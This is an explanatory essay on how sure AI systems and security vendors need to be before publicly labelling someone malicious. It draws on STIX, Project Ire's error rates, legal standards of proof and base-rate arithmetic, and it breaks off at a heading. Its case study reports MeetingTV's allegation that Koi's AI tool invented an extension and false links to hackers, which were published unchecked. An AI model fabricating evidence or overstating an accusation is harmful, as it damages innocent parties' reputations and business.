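# Evidentiary standards before AI systems publicly label an actor as malicious

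## What counts as publicly labelling someone malicious?

A malicious label is a statement, to anyone outside the system that produced it, that an identifiable person, organisation or service does harm on purpose. Security companies and online platforms issued such labels long before they had AI, usually after an employee had reviewed the evidence. AI systems now do a growing share of this work. They assess whether a file is malware (software that harms a computer or its users) or an account belongs to a scammer, and some can report people to the authorities. Anyone who runs such a system must decide how strong the evidence has to be before a result goes to anyone else. That depends largely on the claim being made and who will read it.

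Suppose an automated scanner finds the domain of Harrow Freight, a fictional haulage company, in the code of a piece of malware. The scanner's operator could then claim that the file is harmful, that it contacted Harrow Freight's domain, that the domain belongs to the attackers, that Harrow Freight is the attacker, or that Harrow Freight meant to do harm. Each claim needs evidence that the one before it did not, even though they can all sound like the same accusation made more or less bluntly. Only the last fully labels the company malicious, but a customer who sees its domain on a list of attack sites will probably assume the other claims are true too.

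### From the file to the motive

An analyst only needs to know what the file does to call it harmful. Microsoft introduced an AI agent to make this kind of judgment, Project Ire, in August 2025. Microsoft's *Project Ire autonomously identifies malware at scale* explains that the agent reverse-engineers a file, working back from the finished program to the behaviour of its parts, without any clues to where the file came from or what it is for. The agent's verdict on the file can be sound, but it has no bearing on Harrow Freight because the agent has examined nothing outside the file. Evidence about the file itself can also be ambiguous. Microsoft notes that a program's defences against reverse engineering do not clearly mark it as malicious or benign.

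The word "malicious" can describe what a file does or what a person intends. Many organisations exchange findings about attackers in a common format called STIX, which the standards body OASIS maintains. OASIS's *STIX v2.1* (2025) provides four verdicts on a file: malicious, suspicious, benign and unknown. A file can qualify as malicious by doing things that people generally deem harmful, whatever its author intended. A "threat actor", however, is a person or group whom someone believes to be operating "with malicious intent". A reader can therefore mistake a finding about a file for a finding about the company behind it, even though the file's behaviour alone does not establish the company's intent.

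A domain in a file's code also doesn't prove that the file ever contacted it. VirusTotal, a service that scans files and web addresses, lists every domain in the body of a file under *embedded_domains*, and the sample output in its documentation includes google.com, a legitimate site. A separate list, *contacted_domains*, covers only the domains that the service detected the file contacting. Someone has to run the file or watch the network traffic to establish contact. Even then, contact is weak evidence against the domain's owner, since malware may contact an innocent website just to check that the computer is online. OASIS gives the example of a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, that communicates with a cryptocurrency mining pool. This communication doesn't make the pool part of the attackers' equipment. STIX classifies such observations separately, as facts that "do not capture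 the who, when, or why".

"The domain belongs to the attackers" is a claim about control. STIX has different entries for an actor who owns a piece of infrastructure, hosts it, has broken into it or merely uses it, and for an actor who impersonates somebody else. The choice of entry decides whether Harrow Freight appears as culprit or victim. Criminals may have planted a file on its web server while the company went on taking orders through the same machine. Security staff would call the domain an indicator, which is a technical trace that they take as a sign of malicious activity. Addresses and file fingerprints (short codes computed from a file's contents) can also be indicators. Paine, Whitehouse and colleagues (2023), in *Indicators of Compromise (IoCs) and Their Role in Attack Defence*, rank indicators by the circumstances of their use. The address of a server that the attackers own is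 a precise indicator. An address that a cloud provider keeps reassigning between customers is less precise, and the address of a legitimate server under attackers' control is less precise still. They add that attackers sometimes register domains to pass for a particular organisation, so a domain with Harrow Freight's name in it might never have belonged to the company.

Calling the company the attacker is an attribution, a judgement that a particular actor is responsible for a particular act. In *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, Lin distinguishes attribution to a machine, to the person at the keyboard and to the party ultimately responsible, and warns that identifying one does not necessarily identify the next. In Lin's hypothetical example, an attack on an American defence computer comes from a machine in Arkansas owned by an 84-year-old woman. The man who launched it is a Chinese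 citizen in Greece who belongs to a Russian crime group, and the group's leader is a close friend of a Russian intelligence officer. Forensic work on the defence computer leads first to the woman. Forensics alone cannot show who was typing in Greece, because someone may have stolen the man's login, and deciding whether Greece, China, the gang or Russia is responsible is partly a legal and political matter.

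The same uncertainties would apply to Harrow Freight. Even if the attack were proved to have come through an employee's account, someone could have stolen the password, or the employee could have acted alone. STIX allows for this by letting analysts group attacks that look like one organisation's work without naming the organisation. OASIS's *STIX 2.1 Examples* likewise puts a threat actor's profile, with its aliases, goals and motives, in a separate object from the identity behind it, and analysts must make an explicit claim to link the two. OASIS also tells analysts not to define attribution by where an attack seems to come from.

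Intent needs evidence of its own, because a party can cause harm without meaning to. Lin describes an office in which a spreadsheet vanishes and the network records show that a supervisor's computer deleted it. The supervisor denies deleting it. She may be lying or forgetful, somebody may have tricked her into it, or an intruder may have used her account. Lin also observes that investigators can often tell from a system's behaviour, such as a ransom demand on the screen, that somebody acted deliberately before they have any idea who. That shows that an unknown person meant harm, but it is not evidence of what Harrow Freight's managers knew or wanted.

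### Who receives the statement

An internal alert goes to the people who run the scanner. If "the system" includes those staff as well as their software, the system has not yet labelled anyone malicious, and a mistake mainly wastes an analyst's time. Paine and colleagues write that a defender at this stage, with enough context about an indicator, can simply log it, actively monitor it or block it.

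An automatic block takes effect without anyone deciding the individual case. Staff at the organisation that runs the scanner can no longer open Harrow Freight's website, and the company may lose their business before it learns why. Microsoft's *Project Ire* reports that the agent has built cases strong enough to justify automatic blocking of malware by Defender, the company's security software. Those cases concerned files, and a verdict on a file is the right kind of evidence for blocking that file. Blocking a company's domain requires more. The reach of a block also varies enormously. One firm may block a site for its own office, while a vendor that builds an indicator into its product blocks the site for every customer. Microsoft says Defender scans more than a billion devices a month.

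A private report to the police may have few readers, but they can use legal force. Lin describes how investigators usually take an IP address to the service provider, subpoena the subscriber's name, and arrive at the subscriber's home with a search warrant. The subscriber may not hear of the investigation until then.

An entry on a shared list spreads the judgement to organisations that had no part in making it. Such lists are a form of threat intelligence, which is published or shared findings about attackers, their tools and their infrastructure. Blocklists have the most direct effect, because other systems block the domains, addresses, files or accounts on them. Johnson, Badger and colleagues (2016), in *Guide to Cyber Threat Information Sharing*, point out that organisations that share can improve one another's security as well as their own, and advise participants to set rules on publication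 and distribution. The Traffic Light Protocol, a widely used scheme, marks material as red if it must stay within the original exchange, green if it may circulate in a defined community and clear if anyone may have it.

Such markings control who can receive a finding, but they don't keep its evidence attached. Sharers sometimes remove context to protect privacy, and Paine and colleagues warn that this can greatly reduce an indicator's usefulness. Removing context can also change what the entry appears to assert. "We found this domain in the body of a malicious file" can reach the next organisation as just "harrowfreight.example", and software there may start blocking the domain at once. STIX lets a sender mark an indicator as "compromised" instead of "malicious activity", attach a confidence level and set an expiry date. All three are optional, and an indicator with no expiry date stays valid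 indefinitely.

A published report reaches customers, journalists and search engines, and its author cannot recall the copies. It also tends to describe a culprit and a motive, whereas a list entry is only a string of characters. This ordering of audiences is approximate. For a private individual, a police report can easily be more serious than a blog post that few people read, and a list that anyone can download is already a publication. In general, though, the audience can grow without the evidence getting any stronger, and real automated systems have accused the wrong party in this way.

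### Parties without a name

Leaving out a party's name does not always protect it. A party is identifiable if someone who receives the statement can work out who it means from what they already know or can find out. Harrow Freight's domain contains the company's name, so a list that includes the domain also names the company. A software-signing certificate normally carries the developer's name too. Domain registration records can hold a name, postal address, telephone number and email address, although Lin notes that an intruder may enter false details that implicate a stranger.

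The public can rarely identify someone from an IP address, but a service provider may know who was using it at a given moment. Even providers can't always tell, because some keep the relevant logs only briefly and some put many customers behind a single address.

Lin also distinguishes singling a person out from identifying them. The rhythm of someone's typing may be distinctive enough to show that the same person carried out two intrusions, but an investigator can't name that person from it without matching it against a database of known people. So whether a label identifies anyone depends partly on its audience. The platform that holds the account details, or the user's colleagues, may be able to identify someone from a username that means nothing to a newspaper reader.

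### Ways of being wrong

A false positive is an innocent party that a system flags as malicious. Two common measures of these errors can give very different impressions. The false positive rate is the share of innocent parties that the system flags. Precision is the share of flagged parties that really are malicious, and anyone who is flagged has more reason to care about it. In an early test on nearly 4,000 files that Microsoft's other automated tools could not classify, Project Ire had a false positive rate of only 4%, but its precision was 0.89, so roughly one in ten of the files it flagged was harmless.

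Precision depends on the files being screened as well as the tool. The same agent reached 0.98 on a public collection of Windows drivers (programs that connect hardware to the operating system). Collections differ in their base rate, the share of malicious actors in the population that a system screens. Where almost everybody is innocent, even a low false positive rate can produce more false accusations than true ones, which strongly affects where an operator should set the threshold. These scores also count files, so a precision of 0.98 does not measure the chance that a company whose domain appears in one of them has done anything wrong.

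A system is calibrated when its stated confidence matches how often it is right. If it attaches "90% sure" to many accusations, about nine in ten of them should be true. Microsoft uses "calibration" more loosely for a component of Project Ire that checks the final report against the evidence, so that the agent will "stop at the evidence boundary rather than overclaim". That check is valuable, but an agent could pass it every time and still state confidence levels that don't match how often it is right. A system can also abstain, which means refusing to name anyone when its evidence is too weak. For a file, it can record this with the "unknown" verdict in STIX.

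### Degrees of proof

A standard of proof is the degree of certainty that a decision-maker must reach before taking a given step. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979, reproduced on Justia), a case about committing a man to a mental hospital, the US Supreme Court explained that courts use such a standard to tell whoever decides the facts how confident to be, and to divide the risk of error between the two sides.

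The lowest of the familiar standards is reasonable suspicion, which in the United States allows police to stop someone briefly. Vermont Law Review's *Case Summary* of *Kansas v. Glover* (2020) gives the test as "a particularized and objective basis" for suspecting that person. A mere hunch is not enough, but the bar is still very low. In *Glover* the Supreme Court let an officer stop a vehicle on the inference that its registered owner was driving, a decision that Washburn Law's *How the Supreme Court Got It Wrong* criticizes. Inferring that a domain's owner carried out an attack is similar, and would support about the same level of suspicion.

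Ordinary civil disputes use the balance of probabilities, which American courts call the preponderance of the evidence. The claim must be more likely true than not, so the parties share the risk of error roughly equally. A criminal conviction requires proof beyond reasonable doubt, which places nearly all of that risk on the state. Clear and convincing evidence is an intermediate standard. The court in *Addington* noted that some jurisdictions require it in civil cases about fraud and similar wrongdoing, because a mistaken finding would harm the defendant's reputation as well as cost them money. Falsely labelling someone malicious does much the same kind of damage.

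None of these phrases has an official percentage. The court admitted that it had no direct studies of how jurors understand them, and it suspected that the middle standard was the least well understood. It still chose that standard for commitment to hospital, partly because psychiatric diagnosis is so uncertain that proof beyond reasonable doubt might be impossible. The court therefore considered what psychiatric evidence could show as well as what the individual stood to lose.

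A standard of proof also applies to one proposition at a time. The scanner's operator may be able to prove beyond reasonable doubt that the file is malware without having even a reasonable suspicion that Harrow Freight was involved.

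## How have automated accusations gone wrong?

In December 2025 the security company Koi Security published a report on DarkSpectre, its name for a group of hackers it believed to be Chinese. One of the domains Koi tied to the group belonged to MeetingTV, an American videoconferencing start-up. MeetingTV says that security companies and internet providers around the world then began blocking its services. Six weeks later Koi withdrew its claim about the domain, saying it had no evidence against it, and in March 2026 MeetingTV sued.

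MeetingTV blames an AI system for the mistake, but its court filings contain no direct evidence of that, according to Axios' *Lawsuit accuses AI security company of publishing hallucinated findings*. The case is still instructive because Koi uses AI to analyse software, and an automated system could easily have made each of the errors.

### What Koi claimed

Koi's report was about browser extensions, the small programs that add features to Chrome, Edge or Firefox. The Hacker News' *DarkSpectre Browser Extension* (2025) summarised the findings when the report came out. Koi blamed DarkSpectre for three campaigns that had affected more than 8.8 million users over seven years. In the latest, which Koi called the Zoom Stealer, 18 extensions, most of which passed for videoconferencing tools, collected links to online meetings (some with embedded passwords), meeting topics and times, and details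 of webinar speakers. Koi's researchers called the operation "corporate espionage infrastructure".

According to Antipov (2026), in *«Публичный фасад» китайской мафии*, Koi originally wrote that Zoomcorder, MeetingTV's service for recording meetings, was the public front of a Chinese criminal operation, and that it brought in money and made the rest of the infrastructure look respectable. Koi has since removed its references to Zoomcorder, but an archived copy of the report preserves them.

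Koi now argues that it never accused MeetingTV of being the threat actor. Palo Alto Networks, the much larger security company that bought Koi in April 2026, similarly says that the report analysed internet infrastructure broadly and did not allege crime or deliberate collaboration with hackers, according to CTech's *Palo Alto Networks and Koi Security sued over alleged AI error*. That is a fair description of a list of domains, but it is much harder to reconcile with the passage on Zoomcorder, because a criminal group's front is normally run by the group itself or by someone knowingly acting for it.

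### A domain in the code

Koi published its correction on 12 February 2026. It wrote that MeetingTV's domain had "appeared in code analyzed during our investigation", but that there was "no evidence that this domain is connected or related in any way" to the attackers or their infrastructure. Koi's mistake was to infer a connection to the attackers from the domain's presence in the code.

The same inference would have incriminated some well-known companies. The Hacker News reported that the extensions requested access to more than 28 videoconferencing platforms, including Zoom, Cisco WebEx and Microsoft Teams. Extensions that request access to particular sites normally have to list them in their own files, so a search of those files would probably have turned up Zoom's domain too. No analyst would conclude that Zoom worked for DarkSpectre, because every analyst knows what Zoom is. A little-known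 start-up doesn't have that protection. Software also lacks this background knowledge unless someone supplies it, for example as a list of trusted domains.

Reading the code around the domain would have been a better test, because it could have shown whether the extension sent stolen meeting data there. If the domain appears only among the sites the extension can read, its owner is more likely to be a target or a bystander.

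To show that MeetingTV worked for Chinese spies, Koi had to prove both that MeetingTV controlled the extension and that the people behind the Zoom Stealer had run the two earlier campaigns and were Chinese. For the Chinese connection, it relied on servers rented from Alibaba Cloud, website registrations linked to provinces such as Hubei, Chinese text in the code, and frauds aimed at the Chinese shopping sites JD.com and Taobao. Attackers can plant some of these clues, and even genuine ones would indicate only the nationality of whoever ran the extensions, not whether MeetingTV was involved.

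Doubts about each step also add up. Suppose, for illustration, that an analyst is 90% sure that MeetingTV ran the extension, 90% sure that whoever ran it was behind the earlier campaigns, and 90% sure that the group behind those campaigns was Chinese, in each case assuming that the previous step is right. The analyst should be only about 73% sure of the whole story (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If the analyst is only 50% sure of the first step, the figure falls to about 40%, despite the strong evidence that the group was Chinese. Readers can't see this accumulated doubt if a report states only the conclusion.

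### "Legitimate, for now"

Koi's theory of how DarkSpectre worked made the connections between its parts especially important. In one earlier campaign, Koi had counted nine active extensions and 85 "dormant sleepers", which were harmless at the time. It believed the group was building an audience for them and would later make them malicious through an update. Koi also expected DarkSpectre to have other "extensions that look completely legitimate because they are legitimate, for now".

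There was some basis for this, since Koi said that in some cases the malicious updates had arrived after more than five years. But a sleeper extension looks exactly like an innocent one until its malicious update arrives, so a clean record can't rule an extension out. All the evidence against it has to come from its links to the group, such as a shared server, distinctive code or the same publisher's account.

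Zoomcorder was in the same position. An innocent company would also have a working product that earned money, but Koi treated these facts as signs of a good cover, so MeetingTV could hardly have defended itself by pointing to its ordinary business. An analyst or an AI system can guard against this by writing down, before publication, what finding would make it drop a party from the report. If ordinary business wouldn't count in the party's favour, the evidence connecting it to the group has to be strong enough on its own.

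### The extension MeetingTV could not find

MeetingTV's amended complaint, filed in May, focuses on one such connection. Koi had cited an extension called "Twitter X Video Downloader" as a link between the Zoom Stealer and the wider DarkSpectre operation, and had used it to tie Zoomcorder to both. MeetingTV says the extension doesn't exist and matches none of the identification codes in Koi's report. MeetingTV also says it repeatedly asked Koi for technical details and never received them, according to Techzine's *Koi Security sued over alleged AI-generated report*.

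The list The Hacker News published in December contains some very similar names. It includes a Chrome extension, "X (Twitter) Video Downloader", and two for Firefox, "x-video-downloader" and the misspelt "Twiter X Video Downloader". It also includes a "Zoomcoder Extension", which is one letter short of MeetingTV's Zoomcorder.

These near matches have several possible explanations. Koi may have been writing about a real extension and corrected the spelling of its name without noticing that this made it harder to find. "Zoomcoder" may be a misspelling of MeetingTV's product, or it may be an unrelated program that somebody confused with it. It isn't possible to tell from the names alone, particularly since most of the extensions in this campaign imitated the names of other people's tools.

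An extension's identification code is much more useful because it identifies one particular extension. Anyone who has the code and a surviving copy of the file can search it for MeetingTV's domain and see what the program does with it. Koi published codes for all 18 extensions on the list. If someone had tried to match the extension named in the argument to its code before publication, they would have found that either the extension didn't exist or its name was wrong.

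MeetingTV's case doesn't depend entirely on the extension being imaginary. Even if it turns out to be the misspelt Firefox program, Koi would still have needed evidence linking that program to MeetingTV. By February, Koi itself said it had no evidence connecting the company's domain to the attackers.

### Did AI make the mistake?

MeetingTV alleges that Wings, Koi's own analysis platform, produced the false connections and that Koi published them without adequate human checks. TechRadar's *'The false attributions were the direct product of Koi’s unsupervised reliance'* takes its title from the complaint, which blames Koi's "unsupervised reliance" on the tool. According to SC Media's *Palo Alto Networks and Koi Security sued over alleged AI hallucinations*, MeetingTV also claims that Koi published the report during negotiations over its sale in order to show off its AI. Palo Alto Networks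 later paid $400 million for Koi, Asokan (2026) reports in *Palo Alto-Owned KOI Security Accused Of Publishing AI Hallucinated Findings*. The prospect of a sale might explain why Koi was in a hurry, but it does little to explain how the error came about.

The main evidence for an AI error is the extension that MeetingTV could not find. A language model could have invented it, but a person could also have miscopied a name from a long list, or a researcher could have worked from notes on an extension that was never included in the published list. Any of these would explain the discrepancy, so it does little to show which one happened. MeetingTV is inferring a culprit from ambiguous technical evidence, which is what it accuses Koi of doing.

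Koi's internal records could probably settle the question, since they might show what Wings produced, what the researchers added or removed, and who approved the final text. Palo Alto Networks declined to answer Axios's questions about Koi's use of AI. MeetingTV has asked for an early start to discovery, when each side in a lawsuit must hand over evidence, so that nothing is lost. A company that publishes AI-assisted accusations would be wise to keep such records, as they may be its only way to show that the AI was not at fault.

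Michael Robertson, MeetingTV's founder and chief executive, argues that a human should verify findings like these before anyone publishes them. That is sensible, but its value depends on what the human checks. An editor who read only the finished report would have found a coherent story about a front company. A reviewer would have had to check the extension's code to catch the error, and that check would have worked equally well whether a person or an AI had made the mistake.

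### After the correction

Robertson says he first learned of Koi's report by writing to companies that were blocking MeetingTV. Most didn't reply, but one told him it was acting on the report and sent him a link. Asokan writes that, according to MeetingTV, the companies that blocked its domains include Verizon, Avast and Cloudflare.

Koi issued its correction 44 days after the report, but many of the blocks remained. In early June, nearly four months later, scans that Axios reviewed showed that some security vendors had lowered MeetingTV's domain from malicious to medium risk while others had not. Some vendors had told Robertson that their corporate customers would expect them to keep blocking it. He called getting off the blocklists "laborious and often impossible" because there are hundreds of them and he can't tell which companies use which.

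In July, Robertson still listed Verizon and Palo Alto Networks among the companies blocking MeetingTV. If he is right, Palo Alto Networks, which owns Koi, was blocking a domain that Koi had cleared five months earlier. Antipov reports that Robertson had written to Palo Alto Networks' chief executive asking the company to issue a full retraction, remove MeetingTV's domains from its own blocklists, and help get them removed from everyone else's. Robertson also says that language models now repeat the accusation when people ask about MeetingTV. Adding a note to the original web page does not change a model already trained on the earlier version.

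### Other reasons for the blocks

In April, Koi asked the court to dismiss the case. It argued that security research is protected speech and suggested that vendors may have blocked MeetingTV for other reasons. It pointed to old complaints about the platform and to research by another security firm, Proofpoint, which had also labelled MeetingTV malicious. Robertson told Axios that the dispute with Proofpoint was resolved quickly.

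Robertson also speaks for a related service, WebinarTV, which records webinars and republishes them. In November 2025, before Koi's report, several people complained about WebinarTV in *Stolen Recording by webinartv.us*, a discussion on Zoom's community forum. One wrote that it had obtained a webinar whose registration link had gone only to members of their organisation. 404 Media's *WebinarTV Secretly Scraped Zoom Meetings of Anonymous Recovery Programs* reports that the site posted recordings of support groups for people recovering from addiction. Robertson told 404 Media that the company asks everyone for permission to "promote" their webinars. A comment under his name on Schneier on Security's *Company that Secretly Records and Publishes Zoom Meetings* (2026) says that it records only webinars that are free and open to the public.

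A security vendor might well block a company over complaints like these, so the complaints could weaken MeetingTV's claim that Koi caused all of its losses. They don't make Koi's original accusation more credible, because recording people's webinars without permission is not evidence of working for Chinese hackers. A vendor could list a company as "malicious" for either reason, and someone reading the list couldn't tell which one the vendor meant.

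The number of vendors that blocked MeetingTV is also poor evidence against it. Someone who looked up its domain in January and found several vendors calling it malicious might have assumed that several teams had investigated. But if they all relied on Koi, there was only one investigation, which Koi later partly withdrew. Proofpoint's research would count as a second source only if Proofpoint used its own evidence and made the same accusation against MeetingTV.

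An analyst can test for this by asking each vendor when it added the domain and where the information came from. In the lawsuit, blocks that began before 30 December would support Koi's explanation, while many new blocks in the following days, with Koi as the stated source, would support MeetingTV's.

The court may never get that far, because Palo Alto Networks filed its own motion to dismiss around the start of July 2026. It argued that the law should protect researchers who make mistakes in good faith on matters of public interest, and described the report as "safety research, not competitive mudslinging". The court had not yet ruled in early July.

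### The question Koi did not ask

Asokan quotes an interview in which Robertson said of Koi, "They never contacted us." Researchers sometimes have good reason not to contact a suspect, because a real attacker who learns of an investigation can destroy evidence, move to new servers or lie.

Those risks were fairly small here. Koi had already published research on one of the earlier campaigns that December, so DarkSpectre had reason to expect more research. Koi could also have saved copies of the extensions before writing to anyone. It could then have asked MeetingTV whether it had published the extension and why its domain might be in the code, and checked the answers against the file and the publisher's account.

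Koi could have waited for a reply without delaying its warning to users. It could have published the list of 18 extensions immediately and left out MeetingTV's domain and the passage on Zoomcorder until it had an answer.

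## How sure should a system be before it accuses?

Koi could have waited for MeetingTV's answer before naming it, but a guilty party may keep stealing in the meantime. How sure a system needs to be depends on how the harm of a false accusation compares with the harm of not naming a guilty party.

### The price of each mistake

Take a platform that is deciding whether to tell other companies that one of its accounts belongs to a scammer. Let p be the probability that it does, C_false the harm of accusing an innocent account holder, and C_missed the harm of keeping quiet about a guilty one. Accusing is a mistake only if the holder is innocent, so its expected harm is (1 − p) × C_false. Silence is a mistake only if the holder is guilty, so its expected harm is p × C_missed. The platform should accuse when accusing has the lower expected harm:

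(1 − p) × C_false < p × C_missed

Solving for p gives the threshold:

p > C_false / (C_false + C_missed)

If a false accusation is as bad as failing to accuse a malicious actor, the threshold is 50%, which matches the balance of probabilities. If a false accusation is 19 times as bad, the threshold is 95%. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021) derives the same rule for criminal trials and traces this way of thinking about proof to papers by Kaplan and Cullison in the late 1960s.

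The 19 can't be measured, because it is a judgement about how much an innocent person's reputation and livelihood should count. A platform may be tempted to set it too low, since missed scammers harm its own customers while a false accusation harms a stranger. For comparison, *Liability and Individualized Evidence* (Thomson, 1986) cites a survey that asked judges to express "beyond a reasonable doubt" as a percentage. More than two-thirds chose 95% or less, but almost a third chose 100%.

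C_missed should include only the harm that the accusation itself would prevent. If the platform has already suspended the account and this stops three-quarters of the harm, telling other companies can prevent only the remaining quarter. A false accusation is then 76 times as bad as wrongly staying silent, up from 19 times, and the threshold rises to almost 99%. A platform that can protect people quietly therefore needs better evidence before it accuses anyone publicly.

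The rule is simplified: it leaves out the benefits of correct decisions and offers only two options, when the platform could also investigate further. It also requires p to be an actual probability, which a language model's stated confidence may not be. And the law doesn't adjust its standards so freely. Ross points out in *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* that courts apply the same criminal standard to war crimes and petty theft. That rigidity has an advantage, because a platform that recalculates the threshold for each suspect can always find a reason to lower it.

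### A million accounts

Suppose the platform has a million accounts, of which 100 belong to scammers. Its detector catches 99% of the scammers and wrongly flags only 0.1% of everyone else. It therefore flags 99 scammers and about 1,000 of the 999,900 innocent accounts, so its precision is about 9%.

The system wrongly flags 0.1% of innocent accounts, but 91% of the accounts it flags are innocent. Confusing these two figures leads people to conclude that a flagged account is 99.9% likely to be guilty, a mistake lawyers call the prosecutor's fallacy.

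*The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) works through the same problem for software that detects break-ins on a computer network. Its example is a small office whose computers produce a million log records a day, about 20 of which come from real intrusions. Even if the software caught every intrusion and raised a false alarm on only one innocent record in 100,000, a third of its alarms would be false. At one false alarm per thousand records, only about 2% of its alarms would be real, and Axelsson expected that staff would soon ignore them. Most of the detectors whose published results Axelsson reviewed had false alarm rates well above what the office would need, though a few came close.

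Axelsson concluded that the false alarm rate, more than the ability to spot intrusions, limits the usefulness of intrusion detection software. The platform has the same problem. Catching all 100 scammers instead of 99 would barely change its detector's precision, but wrongly flagging 0.01% of innocent accounts instead of 0.1% would raise it to about 50%.

Working in odds shows how much more evidence the platform needs. Before the detector runs, the odds that an account belongs to a scammer are 100 to 999,900, or 1 to 9,999. Each piece of evidence multiplies those odds by its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if the accusation is true than if it is false. The detector flags 99% of scammers and 0.1% of innocent accounts, so a flag has a likelihood ratio of 990 and raises the odds to about 1 to 10.

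A probability of 95% means odds of 19 to 1. To reach those odds from starting odds of 1 to 9,999, the platform needs a total likelihood ratio of 19 × 9,999, or about 190,000. The detector provides a likelihood ratio of 990, so the platform needs further evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 192.

A second check could supply that if it upheld the flags on 96% of the flagged scammers and only 0.5% of the flagged innocent people. For example, a reviewer might check whether buyers ever received their goods. The platform would then accuse about 95 scammers and five innocent people, and miss five scammers.

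If one missed scammer counts as one unit of harm, accusing everyone the detector flags would cause about 19,000 units, nearly all from false accusations, while accusing nobody would cause 100. Adding the second check also brings the total to 100, with 95 units from the five false accusations and five from the five missed scammers. Acting on evidence that only just reaches the threshold therefore does as much harm overall as accusing nobody. In this example, one scammer escapes for every innocent person accused, so a 95% threshold does not mean that 19 escape for each one. The ratio would be different with other evidence.

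If a wasted review takes an employee a few minutes, a 9% chance that a flagged account belongs to a scammer is almost certainly enough to justify reviewing it. The same rule supports reviewing every flagged account as long as missing a scammer is more than about ten times as bad as wasting those minutes. A detector that is too inaccurate to justify accusations can therefore still help choose which accounts to investigate.

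All of this depends on the base rate, which a platform rarely knows exactly. If there were only ten scammers among the million accounts, evidence that seemed to justify 95% confidence would justify only about 66%. The platform should try several plausible base rates and not accuse someone if the evidence is strong enough only at the higher ones.

### One source or two?

Multiplying likelihood ratios works only if the pieces of evidence are independent among innocent accounts and among guilty ones. Within each group, accounts that the detector flags must be no more likely than the rest to fail the second check.

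A copied list fails this test. Suppose another company publishes a feed of scam accounts copied from the platform's detector. The feed will include all 99 flagged scammers and all 1,000 flagged innocents. A flagged account is equally likely to appear in the feed whether its holder is innocent or guilty, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the probability of guilt stays at 9%. An analyst who mistook the feed for a separate detector of the same quality would combine two likelihood ratios of 990 and arrive at 99%. Anyone who counted the vendors blocking MeetingTV could have made this mistake.

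Light checking by the second company helps only slightly. If it removed one in ten innocent accounts and kept all the scammers, the probability would rise from 9% to just under 10%.

Detectors built separately can still make the same mistakes. For example, two companies' detectors might both wrongly flag people who share an internet connection with a scammer. If the second detector also flags half of the innocent accounts that the first one flagged, its agreement has a likelihood ratio of only about 2, and the probability rises to about 16%. The platform can check for this by running both detectors on accounts it knows to be innocent. Two independent detectors that each wrongly flag 0.1% of innocent accounts should both flag about one in a million. If they both flag hundreds per million, their errors have a common cause.

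Expert witnesses have made the same error in court by multiplying probabilities as if they were independent. In *People v. Collins*, a Los Angeles robbery case from the 1960s, a mathematician testifying for the prosecution multiplied the supposed frequencies of six features of the robbers, including a beard and a moustache, and got 1 in 12 million. The jury convicted a couple who matched, but the Supreme Court of California reversed the conviction, partly because such features tend to go together. In Britain, the paediatrician Roy Meadow told the jury in Sally Clark's trial that the chance of two sudden infant deaths in a family like hers was 1 in 73 million. He had squared the estimated chance of one death, although the same genes or surroundings could have contributed to both. An appeal court later overturned Clark's murder conviction.

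Waiting for more alarms has the same problem. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* analyses policies that wait before responding to a signal, because responding to every signal is costly and ignoring them all makes the detector pointless. But an innocent person who triggers an alarm by working at night will probably trigger it again the next night, and ten alarms with the same cause may provide little more evidence than one.

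### A rodeo and a student

Suppose the platform does get past 95%. Philosophers and legal scholars have argued since the 1970s about whether a high probability is always enough, often using a puzzle that Cohen published in 1977. Only 499 of the 1,000 spectators at a rodeo paid, and there are no paper tickets or witnesses to show which ones. Any given spectator is therefore more likely than not to have sneaked in. On the balance of probabilities, the organiser could apparently sue all 1,000 and win, even against the 499 who paid, which most people find unacceptable.

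Convicting someone on statistics alone seems wrong even when the probability of guilt is higher. Enoch, Spectre and Fisher (2012), in *Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge*, use a version in which only ten of 1,000 spectators bought tickets, so the chance that a particular spectator sneaked in is 99%.

An automated system can easily produce a case like this. Ines, a fictional student, sells second-hand phones on the platform. Her account is new, she opened it through a VPN (a service that hides a user's location), and she is mostly active at night. In the platform's records, 96% of accounts like hers belonged to scammers. Nobody has complained about Ines, and the platform hasn't examined any of her sales, but under the cost rule it should still accuse her.

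If 100 current accounts fit the description, under the rule the platform would accuse all 100, even though about four of the holders are probably honest. Those errors can't be the whole objection, because a platform that accused 100 people on excellent evidence about each of them, at 96% certainty, should also expect to be wrong about four. If accusing Ines is worse, the evidence against her must have some flaw besides its error rate.

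### What connects the evidence to Ines?

Thomson answers that the evidence must have the right causal connection to the alleged act. In one of her examples, a weaving taxi forces Mrs Smith off the road at night, and nobody sees its colour. Six in ten of the taxis in town belong to Red Cab, so the probability that this was one of them is 60%, but Red Cab's share of the taxis has no causal connection with the accident. Testimony from a witness who saw a red taxi would have one, because the taxi's being red would explain what the witness saw. Evidence of a possible cause can also have the right connection. If Red Cab's drivers had been at a drunken company party that evening, the party could explain why one of them was weaving across the road.

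Thomson calls such evidence individualised. It can be less reliable than statistics, as when a witness is wrong more often than the taxi figures would be. Thomson's concern is that a true verdict based on market share alone is "just luck". Sound individualised evidence guarantees the conclusion, and the jury must be sure enough that it has such a guarantee. How sure depends on the stakes, much as in the cost rule, but a high probability from statistics alone isn't enough because it doesn't provide that guarantee.

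This argument fits accusations particularly well because it rests on what people do with a statement. Thomson observes that someone who says "I know" invites others to rely on their word, and that a jury's verdict leads others to impose a penalty. Similarly, if a platform labels Ines a scammer, other companies will close her accounts because they assume the platform has found out something about her.

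The test allows statistical evidence that points to a cause. Thomson accepts, for example, hiring figures that suggest an employer intends to discriminate. In Ines's profile, fraud could explain the VPN, since a scammer might well use one to hide, but so many honest people use VPNs that it is weak evidence. The age of her account and her working hours mostly place her in a group. Records of buyers who paid Ines and received nothing would be much better evidence, because fraud would directly explain them.

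Schmalbeck replied in *The Trouble with Statistical Evidence* that Thomson's main argument was unconvincing. Other critics object that all evidence is ultimately statistical, since we trust witnesses only because witnesses like them have usually been right. Thomson can accept this. We can use past accuracy to judge how much to trust the witness, but the witness's report still depends on the taxi in a way that Red Cab's market share does not.

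### If she had been honest

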